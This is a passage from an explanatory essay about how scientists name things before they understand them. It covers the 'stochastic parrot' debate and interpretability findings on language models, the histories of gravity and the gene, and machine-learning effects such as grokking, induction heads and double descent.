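A better decoder would depend less on how familiar a word is. If its evidence favoured the correct but rare word by 1,000 to 1, that word would still get 99% of the probability. So the effect shows that a model's decoding is unreliable enough for familiarity to change the answer, not that the model can't decode.

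McCoy's forecast would have failed if the models had followed the cipher's rule exactly, because they would then have done equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. People who want to defend "next-token prediction" as an explanation should cite this work, though its argument doesn't depend on the word "just".

### Boards, streets and rhymes

Other researchers have looked for evidence inside models. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no description of the board. Li and colleagues could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that such a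 system can have no model of the world, although the world in this case is only a 64-square board.

A 2024 reply on LessWrong argued that Othello-GPT works out the position with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover particular squares and moves. This is consistent with Li's result, because the model can use such rules to keep a record of the board, but it suggests that the record will be patchy.

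Keyon Vafa and colleagues found this kind of patchiness in a model they trained on taxi routes through New York. It usually gave directions that a driver could follow, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist, and it handled detours badly. They also tested models of Othello. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports that an Othello model's representation of the board is especially fragile when two different positions allow the same legal moves.

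Rofin and colleagues explain both the record and its weakness by following the corrections that a model receives during training. These can reach a calculation in three ways:

- **Direct learning.** The model corrects a calculation because it led to a bad guess about the very next token.
- **Pre-caching.** When the model predicts later tokens, it can look back at its earlier work. A bad guess later on can therefore correct what it calculates now.
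- **Circuit sharing.** The model uses the same parameters at every point in the text. If it learns a calculation because it helps at move 30, it will also carry it out at move 10.

They then measured how much each kind of correction helped build Othello-GPT's record of a square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and higher numbers mean a larger contribution.

| Source of the correction | Squares that affect the next move | Other squares |
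|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning made no clear contribution to tracking squares that don't affect the next move, and the model tracked them because of the other two. The combined effect was also weaker for these squares, which would explain why the model is unreliable about boards that differ only in them.

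Rofin and colleagues tested pre-caching on its own with a string of random letters, followed by the letters that had most often come after "A". To predict the second part, a model has to detect each "A" in the first, even though this doesn't help it predict the next random letter. When they blocked pre-caching, the models could not learn the task. So a model trained on next-token prediction doesn't necessarily compute only what it needs for the next token.

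Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models plans its rhymes. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found activity representing the word "rabbit" inside the model before it began the second line, which ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line with a different ending. When they put in another word, it usually wrote a line that led up to that one. The output still appeared one token at a time, as it would from the machine that chooses its whole reply in advance, so the researchers had to experiment inside the model to show that it had picked the last word before writing the line.

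Even a pure next-token task can require an elaborate method. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's study of how Claude determines where to end a line of text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. It is true that Claude predicted a line break, but nobody could have worked out the curves from that description.

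### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested models' behavior rather than their internals, using rules for invented languages. They wanted tasks in which the meaning of the instructions favors one output and familiar patterns of text favor another. They tested four models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 outputs for each rule.

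One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". Some prompts asked for a story in English. Others listed the rare pairs but still asked for a story in English. The rest said the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely echoed its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often after either kind of prompt that included them. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

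| Model | English story | English story, pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's score with reasoning is misleadingly low because Qwen reasoned in English before writing the story. Removing that text raises the score to 62.9%. Most of the models echoed the prompt a little, but they used the pairs far more when the instructions gave a reason to.

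In a second experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with "-qw". When also told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verbs, although related words appear together in English.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one of them, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copied it would change the meaning. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. A harder version had about 17 rules and an answer that shared no characters with the prompt. The median score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes got the translation exactly right.

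Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can't be relying only on superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. The models' successes support this, and searches of several large collections of training text found no sign that they could have copied the answers. But the results are weakest for Llama, the model that matters most to the argument. Llama was included as a base model, without later fine-tuning, so it comes closest to being *just* a next-token predictor. In the story experiment, its use of rare pairs in the new language was not reliably different from its use of them after only seeing the list. It did better with the verbs and the easier translation.

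Bender and colleagues could also accept all these results and still say the models had no intention to communicate. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a stronger claim that people often attach to the phrase "stochastic parrot", and they say their results are not evidence of humanlike understanding.

### What to expect from a parrot

If the strong version of the parrot claim were true, every model should fail when the right answer looks like nothing in its training text. That forecast is specific enough to test, and it was wrong about Qwen. McCoy's argument implies that models should slip towards familiar wording, as they did with the surgeon riddle, and slip less as they become more accurate. The phrase "next-token prediction" supports neither forecast. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra presumably both produce one token at a time, yet GPT-5.5 scored under 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6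 Astra scored over 60%.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) say the parrot was a good metaphor for early models but doesn't suit newer ones, which write out intermediate steps, check them and try again. They worry that people who picture a parrot will underestimate what these systems can do, and so take fewer precautions and see less need for regulation. They are probably right about the risk, but the metaphor was already too simple for some models without this kind of reasoning. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, and it still kept a record of the board.

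"Stochastic parrot" is still a good warning about responsibility. Bender and colleagues pointed out that a model can produce text without anyone being accountable for whether it is true. No discovery about how a model works internally changes that. A police officer who reads "attack them" in a machine translation still has to ask someone who knows Arabic.

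## How genes and gravity went from placeholder to explanation

Scientists first used "gravity" and "gene" as names for things whose workings nobody knew, and critics called both words empty. Scientists kept using the words and eventually learned a great deal about what they refer to.

### Leibniz's complaint

The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz believed that swirling matter keeps the planets in orbit by pushing them towards the sun. Isaac Newton said only that all bodies attract one another. In a letter printed in May 1712, Leibniz objected that if God had made this a law of nature without providing any means to produce the attraction, it would be a perpetual miracle.

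Leibniz accepted "gravity" as a placeholder for some unknown mechanism that draws bodies towards the centre of the Earth. He thought people could reasonably call gravity an "occult quality" in that sense. But he objected if they meant that there was no mechanism, because then not even an angel could explain it.

Newton drafted a reply, which The Newton Project has published. He wrote that mathematics and experiments had proved the attraction, and that he and his allies left its cause to anyone who could explain it, "whether mechanically or otherwise". He argued that someone who knows how a clock's wheels turn one another has learned a lot about clocks, even without knowing why the weight that drives them falls.

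Newton also asked why gravity should need a mechanism when nobody had found one for inertia. *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* defends this reply and credits him with seeing the limits of mechanical explanation. He was right that explanations have to stop somewhere. But anyone who thinks gravity is as basic as inertia has a reason to stop looking for its cause, so this argument fits badly with Newton's promise to leave the question open.

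Newton's best-known statement about the cause of gravity is "Hypotheses non fingo", or "I feign no hypotheses". It comes from the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition of his *Principia* in 1713, where he also wrote that he had not yet discovered the reason for gravity's properties. He did speculate more than once that a thin substance called ether might cause gravity, but his calculations didn't depend on it.

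In the same passage, Newton writes that any cause of gravity must reach the centres of the sun and planets without losing strength. It must also act on the whole quantity of matter in a body, whereas mechanical causes usually act on its surface. This is a problem for Leibniz, because a stream of matter should push equally hard on a lead ball and a wooden ball of the same size, but gravity pulls harder on the lead.

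The cause must also weaken with the square of the distance, at least as far out as Saturn. Newton's evidence was that the farthest point of each planet's orbit stays in the same place. If gravity weakened with the 2.01 power of the distance instead of the square, that point would move by about 1.8 degrees every orbit.

### The Moon and the apple

Newton could check his law by comparing the Moon with a falling apple. In modern units, the calculation goes like this:

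1. An apple near the ground is one Earth radius from the Earth's centre and accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second.
2. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the centre. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate 60², or 3,600, times less, which is 0.00272 metres per second per second.
3. We can also calculate the Moon's acceleration from its orbit alone. A body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π² × radius ÷ (time for one orbit)². With a radius of 382,000 kilometres and an orbit of 27.3 days, this gives 0.00271.

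The Moon therefore falls about as far in a minute as an apple does in a second, 4.9 metres. It never gets closer to Earth because it is also moving sideways, so the fall only bends its path into a circle.

The check could have failed, and at first the figures didn't match well. In the 1660s Newton used too small a value for the size of the Earth, and found that the apple's acceleration was more than 4,000 times the Moon's. The figures agreed closely once he used a more accurate French measurement.

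Astronomers later used the law to find things they hadn't seen. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used errors in the predicted path of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. He then tried the same method on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves about 43 arcseconds, or an eightieth of a degree, more per century than Newton's law predicts. Le Verrier proposed that another planet, Vulcan, caused the difference, but Vulcan doesn't exist.

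In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the power in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016. He had chosen the number to fit Mercury's orbit, so it was bound to give the right answer there. Later calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out.

In 1915, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit without adjusting any number to fit. According to the theory, matter curves space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. Lead and wood fall alike because the path depends on the curvature, not on what the body is made of. The theory also predicts that gravity's effects travel at the speed of light. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from a collision of two neutron stars reached the Earth within two seconds of each other, after travelling for about 130 million years.

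Leibniz might still have objected that Einstein's equation relates matter to curvature without describing a mechanism that bends space. But unlike a dormitive virtue, the equation explains several of the properties Newton listed and predicts where his law goes wrong.

### A word free from any hypothesis

The monk Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866. When he crossed yellow-seeded plants with green-seeded ones, all the hybrid seeds were yellow. The next generation had 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, a ratio of about three to one. He supposed that each hybrid had one factor for yellow and one for green and passed on one of them at random, and that a seed was green only if it received two green factors.

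If so, one in three of the yellow seeds in that generation should have two yellow factors and grow into a plant that produces only yellow seeds. Mendel grew 519 plants from these seeds, and 166 produced only yellow seeds, close to the expected 173.

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" for such factors in 1909. According to *100 years of the theory of the gene* (Liu, 2026), he shortened it from "pangen", Hugo de Vries's name for an inherited particle, which came from Charles Darwin's theory of "pangenesis". Johannsen complained that old terms carry splinters of discarded theories. *Queer Genes* quotes his claim that the new word was "completely free from any hypothesis".

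The word was not completely free of hypothesis, because Johannsen's definition said that the factors are separate and independent. In 1906 William Bateson and two colleagues had reported that some traits of sweet peas tend to be inherited together. But Johannsen made no claim about what genes consist of. *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene* (Portin, 2002) describes his genes as "calculating units".

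Critics thought the calculations were a trick. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan reported their complaint that genetics "merely restates its facts as factors", much the same charge as in Molière's joke about opium. In *The Theory of the Gene* (1917), Morgan replied that geneticists could predict the results of new crosses, and that this would justify the idea of the gene even if they knew nothing else about genes.

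He also showed that a gene is more than another name for a characteristic. Fruit flies with white eyes also produce fewer offspring and survive less well, and these effects always appear together. In chickens, at least three different genes can produce white feathers. If two white breeds each have a fault in a different gene, and one working copy of each gene is enough for colour, their chicks should be coloured, which nobody would predict from being told only that the parents have a tendency to be white.

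Morgan admitted that people could explain anything by assuming enough genes, and he called this the greatest danger of the method. He therefore demanded the same evidence for each new gene as for the first. When some of his flies appeared with unusually pale eyes, his colleague Calvin Bridges isolated the pale-eyed form and showed by further crosses that a single extra gene caused it.

### Sturtevant's map

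As a student in Morgan's laboratory, Alfred Sturtevant worked out how to map genes without knowing what they were. A female fruit fly has two X chromosomes, and each of her sons receives one X chromosome from her. Suppose one of hers carries the genes for white eyes and miniature wings, and the other carries the normal versions. Most sons have both unusual features or neither, but some have only one. Morgan proposed that this happens because paired chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces, a process he called *crossing over*.

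Sturtevant realised that an exchange should separate two genes more often if they are further apart. He did not know how long a chromosome was, as Caltech's *First Genetic Linkage Map* points out, so he made up a unit. Two genes are one unit apart if 1% of the offspring have a new combination.

ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross* works through one of his crosses, in which 472 of 1,249 flies had new combinations of eye colour and wing size. That puts the genes for white eyes and miniature wings 38 map units apart. Adding more crosses lowered the figure to 34.6, and including flies with a related eye colour lowered it to 33.7.

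A third gene, for vermilion eyes, was 29.7 units from white and 3.0 from miniature. If the genes lie along a line, miniature must be either just beyond vermilion, 32.7 units from white, or just before it, at 26.7. The measured distance between white and miniature was 33.7, which is much closer to the first value. Sturtevant published a map of six genes in 1913, and the table compares some of its distances with direct measurements.

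| Pair of genes | Sum of the steps between them | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| White eyes, miniature wings | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| Yellow body, vermilion eyes | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| Yellow body, miniature wings | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Yellow body, rudimentary wings | 57.6 | 37.6 |

Crossing over explains the apparent failure in the last row. If chromosomes exchange pieces at two places between a pair of genes, the second exchange puts the pair back together, and the offspring look as if no exchange had happened. Double exchanges are more likely between distant genes, so direct counts make those genes seem closer than they are.

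However, the units measure length imperfectly. In *Estudios sobre el crossing over*, Detlefsen and Roberts describe breeding from female flies that produced few new combinations of white eyes and miniature wings. In one line, the share of new combinations fell from about 33% to nearly zero. It seems unlikely that the genes had moved almost on top of each other, so the map shows how often chromosomes exchange pieces, which depends on more than distance.

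Bridges then used rare exceptions to connect genes with chromosomes. If a white-eyed mother mates with a red-eyed father, the daughters should have red eyes, because each gets an X chromosome from him. Occasionally a daughter has white eyes. She must have received both her X chromosomes from her mother. Since sperm normally carry an X or a Y, she should also have her father's Y chromosome, which females usually lack. Bridges found it under a microscope. The Nobel Prize website's *Thomas H. Morgan* calls this an elegant proof that chromosomes carry the genes.

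### From calculating unit to DNA

In 1932, Science News ran the headline *Genes, Once Hypothetical, Now Seen and Photographed*. Two years later, in his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, Morgan said that geneticists still did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that it made no difference to their breeding experiments. He had argued for years that genes are located in chromosomes, so he was describing what the experiments required rather than dismissing the gene as a fiction.

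Morgan was right that the maps did not depend on what genes were made of. Liu reports that Morgan guessed in 1926 that a gene was probably a particle of protein. When Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed in 1944 that DNA could pass on a characteristic from one strain of bacteria to another, geneticists did not have to redraw any maps.

But to explain how a gene copies itself or makes an eye red, biologists needed to know what a gene was. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 model of DNA suggested how the copying works. The molecule has two strands, and each chemical letter on one strand pairs with only one kind of letter on the other, so each strand can serve as a pattern for a new partner. Biologists later found that the gene behind Morgan's white-eyed flies contains the instructions for part of a pump that moves the ingredients of eye pigments into cells. Without the pump, the cells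 can't make the pigments.

As biologists learned more, they found it harder to say what a gene is. According to Portin, geneticists in Morgan's time thought a gene was the smallest unit that could be inherited, be exchanged, mutate or affect the body. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer mapped hundreds of mutations within one small region of a virus's DNA. The smallest unit that could mutate turned out to be a single pair of letters, far shorter than the unit that had an effect. From the 1970s, researchers also found genes split into separate pieces, genes that overlap and genes inside other genes. Portin concludes that none of the older definitions is strictly true.

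The word "gene" is still useful, because a biologist can say which stretch of DNA she means and what it does. But *Models of the Gene Must Inform Data-Mining Strategies in Genomics* warns that branches of genetics have developed rather different ideas of the gene, which can cause trouble when people combine data from those branches.

### Filler terms

The philosopher Carl Craver uses the term *mechanism sketch* for an account that describes some of a mechanism's parts and activities but leaves gaps. A scientist can mark a gap with an empty box or a question mark, or cover it with a *filler term* such as "encodes", "processes" or "represents", which names a kind of activity without explaining how it happens.

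Craver thinks these words are harmless if a scientist can replace them with details or treats them as reminders of work to be done, but that they do damage when people forget they were provisional.

The word "encodes" can be an explanation or a placeholder. In "this gene encodes a protein", a biologist can replace the word with a series of steps. The cell copies the DNA into RNA, and a structure called a ribosome reads the copy three letters at a time and adds the matching building block to the protein. In "this part of the brain encodes memories", biologists know some of the steps, but nobody can yet describe in similar detail how brain cells store a particular memory.

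One of Craver's examples is a model of nerve signals that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations accurately described how potassium ions cross the wall of a nerve fibre. One quantity was raised to the fourth power, as it would be if four independent particles all had to be in position before the potassium could pass. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that a good fit was not evidence for this picture. Biologists later found that potassium passes through channels built from four similar parts. Craver counts the 1952 model as a sketch, although other philosophers think its equations already explained the signal.

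"Gene" can become a filler term when people speak of "a gene for" a behaviour. *Queer Genes* criticises two studies of sexual orientation for assuming that a "gay gene" exists, although they may not have clearly identified one. If "a gene for shyness" means only that shyness runs in families, it adds nothing to that observation. It also obscures other possible causes, since families share homes as well as DNA.

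### The ether

Nineteenth-century physicists had good evidence that light is a wave. All the other waves they knew travelled through something, as sound travels through air, so they supposed that a *luminiferous ether* fills space and carries light. This ether had to be stiff enough to carry extremely fast vibrations but let the planets through without slowing them.

If the Earth moves through the ether, we should be able to detect a kind of wind. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles and brought them together again to form a pattern of stripes. Turning the apparatus should have swapped the paths' positions in the wind and moved the stripes. Each path was about 11 metres long, the Earth travels at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and the light had a wavelength of about 0.00000055 metres. The expected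 shift was therefore

2 × 11 × (1/10,000)² ÷ 0.00000055 = 0.4 of a stripe.

Michelson and Morley found that the real shift was less than a twentieth of this, and probably less than a fortieth.

George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink in the direction they are moving, by about five parts in a billion at the Earth's speed, which would hide the ether wind. Lorentz had a physical reason: he thought that electrical forces hold matter together and that movement through the ether would alter them. But in his fully developed theory, no experiment could reveal how fast anything was moving through the ether. In 1905 Einstein obtained the same predictions without the ether, which he called superfluous.

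The ether had been a useful idea. James Clerk Maxwell used a mechanical model of it while developing his equations for electricity and magnetism, which physicists still use. Laplace had similarly used caloric to correct the calculated speed of sound.

### What the successes had in common

Newton and the early geneticists could calculate with gravity and genes without understanding what they were. Exact figures let scientists notice even small errors. If Newton had said only that gravity gets weaker with distance, nobody could have known that the precession of Mercury's orbit was off by 43 arcseconds per century, a discrepancy Einstein later explained.

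The predictions could also have failed. Mendel's yellow seeds might all have grown into plants with mixed seeds, and Bridges might have looked for a Y chromosome and found none.

It also helps if people can intervene. Geneticists could choose which flies to mate and so separate the effects of one gene from another's. Nobody could move the Moon, but in 1798 Henry Cavendish moved heavy lead balls close to smaller ones hanging from a wire and measured how far the wire twisted. The experiment showed that "gravity" was more than a name for the way planets move and apples fall, because the lead balls attracted each other too. From the twist, he calculated that the Earth is on average 5.48 times as dense as water, close to the modern figure of 5.51.

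Admitting ignorance also had a more practical benefit. Newton's law didn't depend on his guesses about the ether, and Sturtevant's map didn't depend on Morgan's guess about protein, so people could keep using the calculations when the guesses turned out to be wrong. Leibniz's explanation depended on swirling matter, a mechanism anyone could picture, so it failed when the mechanism did.

The ether also gave physicists something to calculate and led to a risky prediction, so these features don't guarantee that a placeholder refers to anything real, but they do make a mistake easier to discover. They also come from two famous successes, which are a biased sample. A fairer test would list the unexplained causes that scientists were naming in, say, 1850, record which ones came with figures, experiments and risky predictions, and only then look up what became of them.

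## Machine-learning phenomena named before they were understood

Physicists and biologists took decades or centuries to explain gravity and genes. Machine-learning researchers can work much faster because they can read and change every number in a network, then retrain it. Even so, they have often named an effect years before they could explain it, and in one well-known case they named a cause that turned out not to matter much.

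### Grokking

"To grok", a verb from a science-fiction novel by Robert Heinlein, means to understand something completely. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) borrowed the word in *Grokking* for something odd they saw in a small network. They trained the network to divide numbers in an arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The training data was half of the 9,312 possible equations, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol.

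Within 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all of the half of the equations it was trained on right. It did no better than chance on the other half, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. Most people would have stopped training there, but Power and colleagues continued. After about 100,000 steps, the network began to solve equations it hadn't been trained on, and after nearly a million, it got almost all of them right.

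The name described this delay and hinted at a moment of insight, but it didn't explain what had changed inside the network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found out for a similar network that adds numbers and wraps around at 113. It works by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles:

1. The network converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of the angles *wa* and *wb*. Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle.
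2. It combines these to get the angle of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
   This has its highest value, 1, when *c* is the right answer. The wrapping takes care of itself, because adding 113 means going around the circle a whole number of times.
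4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One value of *k* would not be enough. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of 113. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so those frequencies had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. They also removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, which raised the loss to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

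They then checked how well the network would have done at each point in training with only those five frequencies. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but the network's results on new sums stayed poor until about 9,400. The sudden improvement came when the network dropped its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute that change to *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training. The circular method needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay favours it.

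The network therefore built its method gradually rather than in a moment of insight, and the memorised answers hid its progress. But this account doesn't cover every case. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or similar regularisation, whereas Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run, which took a million steps. Either something else had the same effect as weight decay in that run, or the delay had a different cause.

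*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research in which some networks learned this kind of addition with a "clock" algorithm and others with a "pizza" algorithm. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of its inputs and has nothing like a neural network's layers.

Later researchers have therefore looked for what determines the length of the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used a theory about the size of a network's parameters to produce grokking on images and language and to remove it on arithmetic. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that a form of linear regression first overfits, then predicts badly for a long time, and finally predicts well. They also derived limits on how long this takes and showed how changing the training settings can lengthen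 or remove the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that one group made networks grok over 50 times faster by amplifying the slowly changing part of the corrections the networks receive.

Researchers have not agreed on one explanation for grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) says the work on circuits did not explain why grokking takes so long, and Nanda and colleagues admit they can't predict when it will happen. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. "Grokking" seems to name the shape of a learning curve, as "fever" names a high temperature.

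It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most of them see each piece of training text only about once, so they don't train for long on material they have already memorised. Looking for grokking in them therefore requires redefining it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) does this by sorting grammar questions by what the training text had already exposed the models to. Models with 35 to 130 million parameters did well on one group before the other. This delay is real but may have little in common with the one in the arithmetic network.

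### In-context learning

OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning famous in 2020. Given a few examples in its prompt, the model could often add small numbers or translate English into French. Calling this "learning" did not explain how the model could do it while its parameters stayed fixed.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed an answer. Language models contain *attention heads*, components that look back over the text and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with the sequence ABCAB, where the natural next letter is C:

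1. A head in an earlier layer marks each letter with the one before it. The C now carries the information "comes after B".
2. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head looks for a letter with that mark and finds the C.
3. It copies the C forward, which makes C more likely as the next letter.

The same steps work for any tokens, including random ones that have never appeared together. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely.

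Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training. Induction heads formed early and quite suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. When they removed the heads from small models, most of the improvement disappeared. The researchers suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but said their evidence about large models was mainly correlational.

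*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two proposed sources of in-context learning, induction heads and *function-vector heads*, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads for a task such as giving the opposite of a word, researchers record each head's average output over many prompts with correct examples. They then scramble the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer shows the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If the model becomes more likely to give the right opposite, the head was carrying information about the task.

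Removing function-vector heads badly damaged the models' ability to learn from examples. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads, except the few that were also strong function-vector heads, did about as little harm as removing random heads.

The two teams reached seemingly contradictory results because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured how often a model gets a new question right after ten examples. When Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above a certain size. Both abilities were called "in-context learning", which made it easy to assume they had the same cause.

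The two kinds of head are related, however. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning to copy helps models develop a more abstract mechanism. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

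More recent work suggests that the balance depends on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reuse the same layers several times, or that start small and grow by copying their own layers. Removing induction heads reduced these models' ability to learn from examples more than it reduced an ordinary model's. The task matters too. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads left two small models performing at chance on artificial sequences, though a model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance.

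Researchers understand induction heads well enough to make predictions about them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a simplified model, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Function vectors are less well understood. The phrase "encodes the task" is one of Craver's filler terms until somebody can show how the later layers turn the vector into the opposite of a particular word.

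### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally expected a model's predictions to improve as it gained parameters, then to get worse once it had enough to fit the noise in its data. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that if the model keeps growing, its error on new data often falls again, a pattern they called *double descent*. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces similar observations back to 1995 and says that the error peaks where a model can only just fit its training data. In linear regression, this is usually where the number of parameters equals the number of data points.

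The name "double descent" describes a curve without explaining its cause. We can produce double descent with two shopping receipts, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to neural networks, through which it became famous.

Suppose apples and pears cost £1 each and bags are free. One customer pays £20 for ten apples and ten pears. Another takes ten apples, eleven pears and three bags, and the cashier mistakenly charges her £21.50 instead of £21. We try to work out the prices from these two receipts, then predict the bill for 20 apples, which should be £20.

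| Parameters | Estimated prices | Predicted bill for 20 apples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the same price for any fruit | Fruit £1.01 | £20.25 |
| 2: apples and pears | Apple £0.50, pear £1.50 | £10.00 |
| 3: apples, pears and bags | Apple £0.97, pear £1.03, bag £0.16 | £19.47 |

With one price, we can't match both receipts exactly, so the mistake has little effect. With two, only one pair of prices fits. The receipts differ by a single pear, so a pear has to cost £1.50, and apples have to become much cheaper to keep the first bill at £20. With three, many sets of prices fit both receipts. We usually choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the mistake in small amounts across the prices, including the price of the bags.

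More data can also make predictions worse. If we have two prices to estimate and only the first receipt, the same rule gives £1 for each fruit and the correct bill of £20. Adding the second receipt makes the number of data points equal to the number of parameters, and the predicted bill falls to £10.

I chose two very similar receipts to make the effect large. But when there are as many parameters as data points, some combination of inputs usually hardly varies in the data, like the single pear. Small errors there become huge errors in the estimates. In *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, McKelvey (2023) explains where the peak occurs using the smallest singular value, which measures how much this combination varies.

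If huge estimates cause the peak, discouraging them should flatten it. *Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) reports that *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, reduces the peak in linear and nonlinear models. In linear regression, dropout works much like a penalty on large parameters.

A few puzzles about double descent remain. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes linear models whose error peaks while they have fewer parameters than data points. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) shows that nonlinear models can have two peaks with different causes. The point where a model only just fits its data also matters for grokking. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, a model near that point may have learned the right pattern but still do badly on new data because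 of leftover noise in its other parameters.

### Internal covariate shift

"Internal covariate shift" named a supposed cause. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced *batch normalisation*, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. If one unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four training examples, the step subtracts their average and divides by their spread, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then learns how much to stretch or shift these numbers. Networks with this step trained much faster.

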